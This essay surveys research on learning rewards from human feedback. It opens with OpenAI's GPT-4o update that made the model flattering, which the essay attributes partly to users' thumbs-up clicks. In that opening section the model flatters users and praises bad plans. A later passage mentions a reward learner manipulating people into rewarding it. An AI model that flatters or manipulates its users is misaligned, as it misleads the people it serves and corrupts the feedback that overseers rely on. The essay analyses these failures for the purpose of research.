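The OpenAI update that made GPT-4o more flattering shows how much harder the problem is when the feedback is a click. OpenAI said that the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data were often useful, but that user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable replies, which probably amplified the shift towards flattery. Each change in the update had looked beneficial by itself, and OpenAI blamed the combination rather than the clicks alone. It had also seen memory of past conversations worsen the flattery in some cases, but had no evidence that this happened broadly.

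Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery, and it gave more weight to the good results from a user trial of the new version. It released the update on April 25 and began to withdraw it three days later. Users' approval had therefore influenced both the training and the decision to release. If approval partly reflected how agreeable the model was, the trial was unlikely to reveal that the model had become too agreeable.

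OpenAI did not isolate the effect of the thumbs-up clicks or publish any data on why people clicked. People often explain the episode by saying that users clicked thumbs-up on flattery because they enjoyed it, and that training on those clicks led the model to flatter. This may be right, but it goes further than OpenAI's own account.

Even if the clicks were the main cause, users could have been judging different things when they clicked. Some may have wanted the chatbot to agree with them, in which case the learned reward was accurate and the conflict was between what users wanted and what OpenAI thought was good for them. Others may have liked a warm tone and put up with the agreement that came with it. A developer could separate those two criteria by collecting feedback on replies that are warm but disagree. Still others may have believed the chatbot when it told them that a bad plan was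 brilliant. They wanted an honest opinion and thought they had received one, so asking them to rate more replies would not have corrected the mistake.

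## Inferring the target and the reward together

A learner can use feedback to estimate both the reward function and what the human meant to evaluate. A developer who cannot tell why users approved of GPT-4o's flattery therefore does not have to pick one explanation in advance.

### One calculation for two unknowns

As before, θ stands for the parameters of the person's reward function, z for the evaluation target and f for a piece of feedback. The learner starts with a probability for every combination of θ and z. After each piece of feedback, it applies Bayes' rule:

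new p(θ, z) ∝ old p(θ, z) · p(f | θ, z)

The sign ∝ means the learner rescales the results so they add up to 1. To find the probability of one reward function, the learner adds the probabilities of all combinations that contain that function.

*Enabling Robots to Infer how End-Users Teach and Learn through Human-Robot Interaction* (Losey and O'Malley, 2019) applies this update to a robot that does not know how a person chooses what to show it, so the person's *teaching strategy* takes the place of z. In the paper's example, a robot sorts screws into short and long but doesn't know where the person draws the line. In each round, the person shows it one short screw. Some people pick a short screw at random, while others pick the longest short screw because it shows where the boundary is.

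The arithmetic is easier to follow with only five screws, of lengths 1 to 5, and every cut-off from 1 to 5 equally likely. If the person shows screw 3, the cut-off must be 3, 4 or 5. Someone who picks a short screw at random shows screw 3 with probability 1/3 if the cut-off is 3, 1/4 if it is 4 and 1/5 if it is 5. Someone who shows the longest short screw picks screw 3 only if the cut-off is 3.

| Cut-off | Probability if the person chose at random | Probability if the person chose the longest | Probability under even odds on the two strategies |
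|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.43 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.26 | 0 | 0.11 |

The robot has also learned a little about the person. The probability that they show the longest short screw has risen from 50% to 56%.

The joint update becomes more useful when the person shows a second screw. Suppose it is screw 2. Someone who always shows the longest short screw could not have shown both 3 and 2, so the robot concludes that this person chooses at random. The first screw is then weaker evidence for a cut-off of 3, and the probability of that cut-off falls from 0.75 to 0.52. A robot that reset the strategies to even odds before each screw would instead raise it to 0.81.

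Going back to even odds would be correct if the person picked a new strategy each time. Losey and O'Malley assume that each person sticks to one strategy, but suggest that a robot could gradually discount old evidence if people change.

They tested the idea on 100,000 simulated users, with ten screws and noisier versions of the two strategies. When both strategies were equally common, the joint learner made fewer sorting errors than robots that assumed a single strategy or kept fixed odds. They then gave the robot a prior of even odds when 90% of users showed screws near the boundary. A robot that kept those odds fixed now did worse than one that assumed everyone used the more common strategy. The joint learner recovered from the wrong prior and eventually sorted as well as a robot that knew each user's strategy.

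The wrong prior did no lasting harm because different cut-offs lead to different patterns of choices, whichever strategy a user follows. This is often not true of votes on an answer.

### Doubt that more votes never remove

Suppose a chatbot gives a curt answer and many users vote on it. The learner must infer whether the content is good or bad, starting from even odds. All the votes share one target, either the content or the curt tone, and p is the prior probability that it is the content. If the target is the content, 90% of votes will be negative when the content is bad and 10% when it is good. If the target is the tone, 90% will be negative either way.

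| What the votes are about | Content | Negative votes expected | Prior probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Good | 10% | p/2 |
| Content | Bad | 90% | p/2 |
| Tone | Good | 90% | (1 − p)/2 |
| Tone | Bad | 90% | (1 − p)/2 |

If about 90% of a very large number of votes are negative, the learner can rule out the first row. The other three rows predict exactly the same votes, so no further vote can change their relative probabilities. The content is bad in two of them, and the prior probabilities of those two add up to 1/2. All three add up to 1 − p/2. The learner's belief that the content is bad therefore tends to

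(1/2) / (1 − p/2) = 1 / (2 − p)

A learner that starts with p = 0.9 ends up at 0.91, and one that starts with p = 0.2 ends up at 0.56. They will never agree, even though both have reasoned correctly from the same unlimited data. A single negative vote takes them most of the way, to 0.83 and 0.55.

This happens because all the users share one target. If each user chose a target independently and 20% of them judged content, good content would get 74% negative votes on average and bad content would get 90%. With enough votes, the learner could tell the two apart, but only if it used the correct 20% figure. If it assumed that 90% of users judge content, it would predict only 18% negative votes for good content and would treat a result of 74% as strong evidence that the content is bad.

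More votes on the same answer do not help when the target is shared, but votes on a different answer can. Suppose the developer also shows users a polite version of the answer with the same content. If users are voting on tone, only 10% of the votes on this version should be negative. If they are voting on bad content, 90% should still be negative.

| Prior that votes are about content | Belief that the content is bad, after many votes on the curt answer | After two more votes, both negative, on the polite answer | After many votes on the polite answer, 10% of them negative |
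|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.91 | over 0.99 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.96 | 0.50 |

For the learner with the lower prior, two negative votes on the polite answer are far more informative than any number of votes on the curt one. If users like the polite answer, the learner finds out that they were voting on tone. It then has no evidence about the content, so its belief about the content returns to even odds. The developer would need another source to judge the content, such as people who check the facts.

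The comparison works only if the rewrite changes nothing except the tone and users judge the same thing in both versions. A polite version that also adds an explanation would bring back the ambiguity.

### Why simplicity does not settle it

When several explanations fit the evidence equally well, choosing the simplest cannot, in general, separate what people value from how they act on it, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

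They describe a person as a reward function plus a *planner*, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's biases and mistakes. Clicking thumbs-down is also behaviour, so for feedback the planner combines the feedback model and the evaluation target, converting what someone values into a click.

Suppose a learner already knows what the person would do in every possible situation. It still cannot recover the reward function, because for any reward function there is some planner that produces exactly this behaviour. One such planner ignores the reward function and always gives the observed policy. Three explanations of this degenerate kind fit any behaviour at all:

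- The person values nothing, and would act this way whatever they valued.
- The person values taking exactly the actions they take, and always chooses the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The person dislikes exactly the actions they take, and always chooses the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. Given the shortest program for any planner and reward function that fit the behaviour, one short extra step, applying the planner to the reward function, produces the behaviour. Another short step turns the behaviour into any of the three degenerate explanations. These are therefore never much more complex than the simplest explanation that fits.

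A similar trick reverses the true explanation by changing the sign of the person's reward function and adding a step to the planner that changes it back. The behaviour stays the same and the program is hardly any longer, so we cannot tell what a person wants from the exact opposite by preferring simpler explanations. Whatever policy an agent then follows, its regret is at least half the worst possible under some reward function that fits the behaviour.

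The argument depends on a programming language in which these steps are short. A contrived language could assign the true explanation a single character and make everything else very long. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the true explanation is more complex than the degenerate ones. This is plausible, because a true account of human bias would need a lot of detail, such as why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. If they are right, a preference for simplicity favours wrong answers. Even if they are wrong, the reversed explanation is still about as simple as the true one.

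Knowing how a person reached a decision could help show what they wanted. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker with Bob and calling his bet. She may want his money and think her cards are better. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and think from his confident play that he will win. These two reward functions are exact opposites, yet both explain the call. The steps in Alice's reasoning would show which is correct, but only to someone who knew what each step referred to, and nobody can yet read a human brain that way.

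Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about what people value or how rational they are that it cannot get from behaviour. People often agree about what someone else wants, so they must share some of these assumptions. A prior over intent is also a normative assumption. The learner in the voting example considered only two targets and took the vote probabilities for each as given, which excluded a user who votes against whatever they like. Without such restrictions, even unlimited votes would not have ruled out anything about the content.

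### Learning people's biases from demonstrations

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) explored which assumptions are enough in practice. They give the example of a student who expects a paper to take two weeks, starts it a month early and still misses the deadline. A learner that treats mistakes as random cannot tell that the student underestimated the work, and might conclude that the student wanted to finish even later.

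In their experiments, simulated agents moved around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some agents could plan only a few steps ahead, some misjudged the risk of slipping, and some were diverted by small rewards along the way. A neural network was trained to infer both the agents' planner and the value of each square. This always relied on the assumption that an agent plans the same way on similar grids.

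That assumption alone does not rule out the reversed explanation, so Shah and colleagues tested two additional assumptions, one at a time. The first was that the true rewards were known for 7,000 of the 8,000 grids, so the learner could use them to fit the planner separately. The second was that agents are close to optimal. In that version, training first fit the network to imitate an optimal agent, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together.

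| What the learner assumed | Share of the possible reward it earned, averaged over all agents |
|---|---|
| The agent is optimal | 67% |
| The agent is Boltzmann-rational | 80% |
| The agent always plans in the same way, and some rewards are known | 90% |
| The agent always plans in the same way and is close to optimal | 86% |
| The agent always plans in the same way | 3% |

The learner in the last row had learned almost nothing useful about the rewards, yet it was the best at predicting what agents would do when the walls moved. For an optimal agent, it predicted 72% of actions correctly, compared with 64% for the same method with a near-optimal start. Its planner and rewards predicted actions well together, but the rewards were wrong by themselves. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem allows this failure, and here it occurred in an implemented system.

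Learning the planner also reduced the reward earned. For an optimal agent, a learner with an exact model of the planner earned 98% of the possible reward, while the learned planners earned about 87%. Shah and colleagues found that this loss outweighed the benefit of adapting to biases. The loss reflects the neural planners of 2019, and better networks should reduce it. The extra assumption would still be needed, since the learner without it was already the best predictor.

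All the agents were simulated, and Shah and colleagues doubt that real people have the same biases in every task. The same doubt applies to feedback, since someone may judge medical answers by their accuracy and small talk by its warmth. A learner that pools these judgments would then be wrong to assume a single planner.

### Signals whose meaning is unknown

Joint learning can work very well when the setting supplies the right assumptions. In *The Open Vault Challenge*, Grizou (2019) built a vault that a user opens by entering a four-digit code with unlabelled buttons. For each digit, the screen colours some numbers yellow and the rest grey, and the user presses a button to indicate the colour of the number they have in mind. The vault has no preset mapping from buttons to colours, so it has to infer the code and the meaning of the buttons at the same time.

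For each digit the user might have in mind, the vault checks whether the presses would be consistent. The small invented example below has four possible digits and two buttons, A and B. The last four columns, one per digit, give the colour the user would have been reporting if they had that digit in mind.

| Numbers in yellow | Button pressed | Digit 1 | Digit 2 | Digit 3 | Digit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
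| 1 and 2 | A | yellow | yellow | grey | grey |
| 1 and 3 | B | yellow | grey | yellow | grey |
| 2 and 3 | A | grey | yellow | yellow | grey |
| 1 and 4 | B | yellow | grey | grey | yellow |

If the digit were 1 or 3, button A would have meant yellow once and grey once. If it were 4, button B would have changed its meaning. Only digit 2 gives each button a constant meaning, so the vault learns that the digit is 2 and that A means yellow. The fourth display ruled out digit 4, which was still possible after three rounds if both buttons meant grey. That possibility is a small version of the person who acts the same way whatever they value.

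Grizou's method also works when users click anywhere on a screen, and he planned a version for spoken words in any language. Researchers had already studied the same problem for robots (including Lopes, Cederborg and Oudeyer in 2011) and for devices controlled by brain signals. The method needs a list of possible goals, a user who keeps to one goal and one code, and displays on which different goals call for different signals. It must also be given the evaluation target, meaning what each signal is about. In the vault, every press reports the colour of the intended digit, so the method doesn't have to infer the target along with the code.

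*Interaction-grounded learning* doesn't need a list of goals. Xie, Langford and colleagues (2021), in *Interaction-Grounded Learning*, imagine a smart speaker whose owner has an unusual way of sounding pleased or annoyed. The speaker observes a situation, takes an action and hears a reaction. The action was either right, with a reward of 1, or wrong, with a reward of 0, but the speaker never observes which. It has to learn a policy together with a *decoder*, which gives each reaction a score between 0 and 1. Xie and colleagues prove that this is possible under three conditions:

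- The reaction contains information about the reward.
- For a given reward, the reaction does not depend on the situation or the action. The owner sounds just as pleased by the right song as by the right weather forecast.
- Actions chosen at random are usually wrong.

The learner searches for the policy and decoder that together improve most on random behaviour, as scored by the decoder. Under the second condition, this improvement equals

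(policy's true average reward − random behaviour's true average reward) × (average score of reactions to right actions − average score of reactions to wrong ones)

A product can be large because both factors are positive or because both are negative. The learner could therefore find a good policy with a correct decoder, or a terrible policy with a decoder that mistakes annoyance for pleasure. Suppose one of ten actions is right in each situation. The correct solution scores (1 − 0.1) × 1 = 0.9 and the reversed one scores (0 − 0.1) × (−1) = 0.1, so the learner chooses correctly. With two actions, both solutions score 0.5 and the learner cannot tell them apart. The assumption that random actions usually fail therefore excludes Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed explanation.

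The second condition is very strict, and *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-Inclusive Feedback* (Xie, Saran and colleagues, 2022) relaxes it. In the paper's example, a person thinks of a number, a computer displays a guess and a brain scan records the reaction. The scan also reflects which number the person is looking at, so it depends on the action. The method learns a separate decoder for each action. To avoid reversing any decoder, it needs, for each action, a way of behaving under which that action is known to be mostly right or known to be mostly wrong. The reaction may now depend on the action, but for a given action and reward it still must not depend on the situation. Some such condition is unavoidable, because a reaction that only repeated the situation and the action would give the learner no information about the reward.

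### Whether ordinary feedback meets the conditions

Clicks on chatbot replies break the condition about the situation. Users of the chatbots in *CharacterFlywheel* tended to click thumbs-up as they said good night, so replies of the same quality drew different reactions at different points in the conversation. Some users in the LMSYS data praised the model for agreeing to an improper request, so their praise also depended on what they had asked for. The 2022 method does not allow for either dependence. It also needs a limited set of actions that recur, but a chatbot seldom writes the same long reply twice.

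The condition about random actions does hold, because random text is nearly always a bad reply. This lets a developer exclude users who click thumbs-up on replies they dislike. It does not help the developer choose between accuracy and flattery, because random text is neither. Interaction-grounded learning assumes that each reaction reflects a single hidden reward. If users were responding to tone, a method that worked perfectly would learn to produce a pleasant tone.

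Grizou's conditions are more realistic for some robots than for chatbots. Someone who uses gestures to guide a robot arm to one of six objects has a single goal from a short list, and the arm can make movements that the person would react to differently depending on which object they want. A chatbot user may change their mind halfway through a conversation, and no developer can list everything they might want. The developer can still choose what to display, as in the vault example. Showing a polite version of a curt answer separates two interpretations that had fit every earlier signal, as the fourth display did in that example.

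### Keeping old feedback open to reinterpretation

All these methods rely on a designer to list the possible meanings of a signal or to state the conditions it satisfies. In *Learning Normativity*, Demski (2020) wants a learner that can revise those assumptions as well. A learner can treat feedback as uncertain by allowing, say, a 10% chance that any click was a slip, but that does not correct a systematic misunderstanding. For this the learner needs *reinterpretable* feedback, which means it keeps the original signal and can later revise its interpretation.

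The joint update already does this to some extent, as when the second screw changed the meaning of the first. But it can only move probability among the interpretations on its list. If the list contains only "content" and "tone" but users were complaining about a slow connection, the learner will still settle on one of the two.

Demski compares the ideal learner to a child learning a language. Adults make mistakes, cannot state all the rules of grammar, and recognise correct usage more reliably than they produce it. The child treats adults' speech and stated rules as evidence about correct usage, without taking either as final. Similarly, people could comment on an AI system's replies, on how it interpreted earlier comments, and on how it learns to interpret them.

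Demski also sketched a design built from *quantilizers*, which choose at random from the best few percent of a set of relatively safe options instead of taking the best one. Demski says the design fails the requirement for reinterpretable feedback, because someone has to translate each piece of feedback into a change to the system's beliefs, and the system cannot revisit that translation later.

In *Communication Prior as Alignment Strategy* (2020), John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, proposes the more specific starting assumption that the person chose the signal in order to be understood. In Wentworth's example, Alice has a red triangle, a blue square or a red circle. She wants Bob to know which, but can only send "My object is round", "My object is red" or "This is not a pipe". Taken literally, "red" leaves the triangle and the circle equally likely. But if Alice had the circle,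 "round" would have identified it with certainty. Bob can therefore infer that "red" means the triangle, and by similar reasoning that "not a pipe" means the square.

Bob's calculation starts with P₀, the probability of each object X given only the literal meaning of the message M. He then updates on Alice's reason for choosing it:

P₁(X | M) ∝ P(M is the message that maximises P₀(X | M), given X) · P₀(X | M)

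He can repeat the step with P₁ in place of P₀ on the right-hand side of the first factor, and so on, but in this example nothing changes after the first step. The same reasoning applies to the screws. Taken literally, screw 3 leaves cut-offs of 3, 4 and 5 equally likely, but among the screws a person with a cut-off of 3 could show, it gives that cut-off the highest probability. A person trying to be understood will therefore show the longest short screw, so the communication prior picks out one of the two teaching strategies instead of starting from even odds.

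The method is incomplete because many codes can satisfy the requirement that each message is the best available. Almost any code that respects the literal meanings would work if Alice and Bob both knew it. If Bob starts from the literal meanings, he will arrive at one of these codes, and he will misread Alice if she has another in mind. Wentworth adds that people do not reliably think through several layers of implication, so a learner would need a realistic model of how they choose their words. Clicks are even harder to interpret, since many users are not trying to tell the developer anything and may click thumbs-down in irritation without considering what a reward model will infer from it.

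Wentworth hopes that the model of the person need not be exact. If it is close enough, the learner could treat the model, and even its own code, as another imperfect message and correct the errors in it. Demski objected that this builds in a particular theory of communication, which the system may never get beyond. Wentworth largely agreed, and said there was essentially no theory showing that it could. Wentworth also says that the proposal by itself solves almost none of the core problems of alignment.

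Both proposals face a regress. To learn how to interpret clicks, a system needs evidence about interpretation, such as a person's comments on its past mistakes. It must interpret those comments too, which takes further evidence, and so on. Demski replies that the levels should share what they learn, so that a lesson about misreading clicks also improves how the system reads comments. This could make the higher levels learnable from limited feedback, but the system would still have to start from some assumption. Comments are behaviour, just as clicks are, so Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem covers every comment a person might make.

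In a later post, *Complete Feedback*, Demski argues that restricted kinds of feedback can never rule out every unwanted hypothesis. For example, a system that learns only from rewards cannot rule out the hypothesis that "good" means whatever the person will reward, even if the system has manipulated them into it, because this hypothesis predicts every reward correctly. Demski therefore wants trainers to be able to reject a hypothesis directly, by changing any part of the system's beliefs. One objection in the discussion of the post is that further training may circumvent a change that makes the system worse at its training objective. Demski calls the ability to change beliefs directly necessary but not sufficient, since trainers would still have to recognise bad hypotheses.

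The regress matters less if a learner only needs to start with a roughly correct idea of what it means to be helpful, because it might then interpret most corrections properly and improve from there. Nobody has measured how rough that first idea can be before corrections make the system worse. People reasoning about methods in general also tend to overlook things they would notice in a particular case. Asking users how a chatbot should interpret votes may therefore be less informative than showing them the polite version of the answer and counting the votes again.

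## How a wrong assumption about feedback distorts the reward

A learner that infers what the human meant to evaluate still starts from a list of possible meanings that someone chose. Most reward learners don't infer this and instead rely on one fixed model of feedback. No fixed model describes people exactly, so it matters whether a slightly wrong model leads to a slightly wrong reward or a completely wrong one.

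Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved that both can happen. Their theorems concern demonstrations of a task. As with comparisons, the learner picks the reward parameters that make the recorded actions most probable. The error in the reward is the squared distance between the learned parameters and the true ones. The error in the feedback model is a *divergence*:

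divergence = Σ P(action) · log(P(action) / Q(action))

P is the true probability of the action and Q is the probability the learner assumes. The divergence is zero when P and Q are equal everywhere. If someone clicks thumbs-down 60% of the time and the learner assumes 50%, the divergence is 0.02.

### How a tiny error can ruin the reward

The first theorem covers any task with continuous actions, any dataset and any assumed model. However small a limit we put on the divergence, some possible person stays within it in every situation, yet the squared error in the reward learned for that person is more than half the largest possible squared distance between two reward functions. The recorded actions are the ones this person is most likely to take, so the result doesn't depend on unusual behavior.

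Hong and colleagues illustrate this with someone who picks a number between 0 and 1. If their reward parameter θ is near 0 they prefer low numbers, and if it is near 1 they prefer high ones. The person picks 1, so the learner concludes that θ is close to 1. But suppose that people with θ near 0 greatly overrate numbers within a tiny distance of 1. The probability density of their choices then peaks at 1, so the true θ could be close to 0. These people would still hardly ever pick a number in such a narrow interval, so the divergence between the learner's model of their choices and their actual behavior is tiny.

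Constructing such a person requires looking at the dataset first and then placing a quirk at every recorded action. Hong and colleagues call this adversarial and doubt that it would happen in practice. The example also depends on an unrepresentative dataset. A person with this quirk would still pick low numbers more often than high ones, so a large enough sample of their choices would correct the learner.

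### When small errors stay small

The second theorem adds an assumption, *strong log-concavity*. Take the logarithm of the probability of an action and plot it against the reward parameters. The curve must bend downwards everywhere, at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature c, so it can have only one peak. If this holds for both the person's real behaviour and the learner's model, then

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) · average divergence

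The divergence here is an average over the situations the person meets. If c is 0.5 and the divergence is 0.02, the average squared error is at most 0.08, which corresponds to a distance of about 0.28. Halving that distance requires a model with a quarter of the divergence.

With unlimited data, the learner picks the reward that fits best under its own model. The true reward may fit worse, but by no more than the divergence. Because of log-concavity, a reward at distance d from the best-fitting one fits worse by at least c·d²/2, so the divergence limits how far away the true reward can be. The theorem also assumes that a correct model would recover the true reward exactly from the same data, so it leaves out ordinary ambiguity.

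Log-concavity fails when an action makes sense for low and high values of a parameter but not for those in between. In one of Hong and colleagues' examples, a person in the middle of a three-by-three grid should go up if the parameter is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10. Seeing them go up is evidence for both ranges, and a small error in the model could lead the learner to infer the wrong one.

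The same reasoning works for clicks and comparisons, since it uses only the probability of each signal. But c may be very small. In a Bradley–Terry comparison with β equal to 1 and θ as the difference in value between the two options, the curvature is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing the first option. If the possible values of θ let p range from 5% to 95%, c is 0.0475, and a divergence of 0.02 allows a squared error of 0.84 instead of 0.08. With several features, a single comparison has no curvature in some directions, so the data as a whole must vary every feature. The first theorem is harder to transfer, because a choice between thumbs-up and thumbs-down has no narrow interval in which a quirk could go undetected.

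But mistaking what people were evaluating is rarely a small error. In the earlier example, users voted on the curt tone of an answer while the learner assumed they were voting on its content. When the content was good, the learner expected 10% of votes to be negative, but 90% were. That is a divergence of 1.76. Even with c at 0.5, the theorem allows a squared error of 7, which for many reward functions rules out nothing. The second theorem is therefore reassuring about mild biases, but much less so about a learner that is wrong about what people were judging.

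### Experiments with simulated and human biases

Hong and colleagues measured the reward error in practice. In three grid tasks, the learner had to infer how much a goal was worth from the way a simulated person moved. A closer stopping point was worth less, and 30% of moves went in an unintended direction. Some simulated people underestimated this risk, and others cared too little about later rewards. In a second set of tasks, based on the game Lunar Lander, the learner had to infer where the landing pad was from pilots who misjudged their engines or had not finished training. In all the tests, the reward error rose gradually with the divergence.

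They also collected flights from 10 people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they reached an off-centre pad. They trained a neural network to imitate the pooled flights and treated its behaviour as the true human behaviour. The learner modelled the human as a mixture of this network and a near-optimal pilot. The learned reward became more accurate as the network's share of the mixture increased.

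This is encouraging but limited. Each task had a single unknown number, so the learner could not confuse one feature with another. Mixing in the human network also moves the model straight towards the truth, which a designer who doesn't know the truth can't do. For some biases, the theoretical guarantee is also weak. The discount rate is how much a reward counts if it arrives one step later, and Hong and colleagues bound the divergence that a wrong rate can cause. For values close to those in the grid tasks (five actions, rewards of up to 4, and discount rates of 0.98 and 0.97), the bound is about 667.

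### Which feedback models tolerate mistakes

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) examines which wrong assumptions are harmless. It considers demonstrations with unlimited data and compares the Boltzmann-rational model with two others: the optimal model, in which the person always takes a best action, and the maximum-entropy model, in which the person maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness in their actions.

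| Assumed model | When the learned reward has the right best policies | When it ranks all policies correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational | The person takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | Only β is wrong |
| Maximum entropy | In some further cases that are hard to describe simply | Only the size of the bonus is wrong |
| Optimal | Never, if the model is wrong in any way | Never |

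The Boltzmann model is the most tolerant of wrong assumptions about how a person behaves. A web summary of the paper *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of someone who usually takes the best action and otherwise picks at random. A learner that wrongly assumes this behaviour is Boltzmann-rational will still find the correct optimal policies. The optimality model lacks this tolerance because it interprets every mistake as a sign of what the person wants.

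The first row also shows that the Boltzmann model is safe only if the best action remains people's most common one, however many errors they make. Someone who judges the wrong thing in the same direction every time will break this condition.

None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount rate or a wrong belief about how actions affect the world. A follow-up, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), measures how far the learned reward is from the true one on a scale where 0 means that they rank all policies in the same order and 1 means that they rank them in opposite orders. It proves that no distance below 0.5 can be guaranteed, however small the mistake.

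For example, suppose a reward function gives 900 for entering a room, subtracts 100 for each further step inside and subtracts 1,000 for leaving. If a reward one step later counts for 90% of one now, the rewards and penalties for any visit add up to zero, so they never affect what a person does. If it counts for 91%, even the shortest visit adds up to -10. A learner that assumes 90% can't tell from behaviour whether such rewards and penalties belong in the reward function. If the true rate is different, they could outweigh everything else the person cares about. Designers can exclude such reward functions in advance, but Skalse and Abate point out that this is only safe if the person's own reward function is still allowed.

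They also proved that, for any model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward, even a tiny error in the predicted behaviour can almost completely reverse the ranking. Much of the apparent disagreement with Hong and colleagues is about how to measure error. Suppose someone values warmth at +0.01. With β at 1, they choose a warm reply over an otherwise identical cold one 50.25% of the time. If they valued warmth at −0.01, they would choose it 49.75% of the time. A model that is off by half a percentage point can therefore get the sign wrong. This mistake is negligible by Hong and colleagues' measure, since the parameters differ by only 0.02, but as large as possible by Skalse and Abate's, because a policy trained on the learned reward would seek coldness instead of warmth.

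If the person is almost indifferent, the mistake does them little harm, and Hong and colleagues' measure is the better guide. But only the product of β and the reward can be inferred from choices, so an annotator who cares a great deal about warmth but clicks carelessly will produce the same percentages. For that annotator, the reversal is serious. Skalse and Abate also object that Hong and colleagues assume a single best-fitting reward, which rarely exists in real data, and don't establish how often log-concavity holds.

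The results about discount rates matter less for comparisons of complete chatbot replies, where nothing follows the reply that could be discounted. They matter more for agents that take many steps, particularly if people judge regret, which depends on what they think could still happen.

### When many rewards fit the same feedback

Even correctly interpreted feedback usually fits several possible rewards, and an ordinary learner picks one of them arbitrarily. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) instead keep every reward that fits the feedback. They choose the output whose worst error across those rewards is smallest, and report how large that error could be. Their framework covers comparisons as well as demonstrations.

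In one illustration, a simulated person called Alice assigns values to three kinds of object on a road. The task is to estimate how much more she values one driving policy than another, and the true difference is 0.39. After six pieces of feedback, the rewards that still fit imply differences from −0.62 to 1.02. The method outputs the midpoint, 0.20, with an error bound of 0.82. An arbitrary choice from the set could be wrong by as much as 1.64. Because the range includes negative numbers, the feedback doesn't determine which policy Alice prefers, and an ordinary learner would not indicate this.

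The guarantee holds only if the true reward is in the set. If Alice meant one of her comparisons as a judgement of style and the learner treats it as a judgement of the objects, that comparison may exclude the true reward, and the worst-case figure is then no longer guaranteed. A cautious designer could include the rewards that fit her comparisons under any plausible target. The range would be wider, but it would also reflect the uncertainty about what she meant to evaluate.

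### Wrong beliefs about the options

Some wrong assumptions about feedback distort the reward much more than others. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) studies learners that are wrong about which options a person considered. In one example, a shopper notices only an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging and buys it. A robot wrongly assumes that the shopper also considered the cheaper, larger pack beside it, and infers that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

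In the experiment, simulated people demonstrated paths across four grids containing lava. Each person gave the best demonstration among the options they had, but the learner assumed they had a different set of options. The table shows the average return lost compared with a learner that knew the real options. A negative number means the wrong assumption happened to help.

| Did the person have the best option? | Mistake in the learner's list | Average loss |
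|---|---|---|
| Yes | Leaves out some of the person's options | 0.04 |
| Yes | Adds options the person didn't have | −0.04 |
| Yes | Both | −0.001 |
| No | Adds options, including the best one | 0.23 |
| No | Both | 2.06 |

The figures in the first two rows mirror each other because, if the person would give the same demonstration from either list, swapping the real list with the assumed one turns a loss into an equal gain. Freedman and colleagues proved that the average loss is then zero when each list is equally likely to be the real one. Leaving options out tended to make the learner overconfident, while adding them tended to make it underconfident.

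The last row is the dangerous one because the learner can infer the opposite of what the person wants. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person can choose between paths worth 1 and 2 and picks the one worth 2. If the learner thinks the available paths were worth 2, 5 and 8, it will conclude that the person prefers the worst path. In one of Freedman and colleagues' simulations, the person disliked both lava and long journeys but had only bad paths available. The path they chose was the longest on the learner's list and crossed the most lava, so the learner concluded that they liked both.

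Such reversals were uncommon. The median loss was zero for every kind of mistake, and a few extreme cases, the worst with a loss of 24.7, pulled up the average in the last row. But a realistic bias also led to a loss in a separate test. The simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal, because people tend to think of a goal as the end. The learner assumed the person had also considered a path that avoided the lava by never reaching the goal, and that one mistake caused a loss of 0.67.

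Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should err towards a long list, which makes the last kind of mistake less likely. This advice would not help in the peanut example, where the robot's list was already too long. When the person had only one option, adding better ones to the robot's list is enough to reverse the inference.

Comparisons largely avoid the problem because the person sees both options. With thumbs-down clicks, corrections and rewritten replies, the learner has to infer what other options the person had in mind. If a user who knows little about a subject accepts a mediocre answer, the learner may treat this as a preference for that answer over a better one the user had not thought of.

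### Mistaking ordinary behaviour for teaching

People who know that a machine is learning from them may act in order to teach it. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, call people *pedagogic* if they do this and *literal* if they simply pursue what they value. They asked whether it does more harm to assume that a literal person is pedagogic or that a pedagogic person is literal.

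Suppose a robot knows that people may walk on the pavement but not whether they may also walk on the grass. If the grass is allowed, a literal person is equally likely to use either, while a teacher always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. The robot starts from even odds and sees someone on the pavement. If it assumes the person is literal, it raises its probability that the grass is forbidden to 67%. If it assumes the person is teaching, it becomes certain that the grass is forbidden. That certainty is unjustified if the person was literal, and the 67% estimate is too cautious if the person was teaching.

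Milli and Dragan proved that the order is the same in any task where the person and the robot share the same goal. From best to worst, with ties possible, the combinations are:

1. The person teaches and the robot expects teaching.
2. The person teaches and the robot expects literal behaviour.
3. The person is literal and the robot expects literal behaviour.
4. The person is literal and the robot expects teaching.

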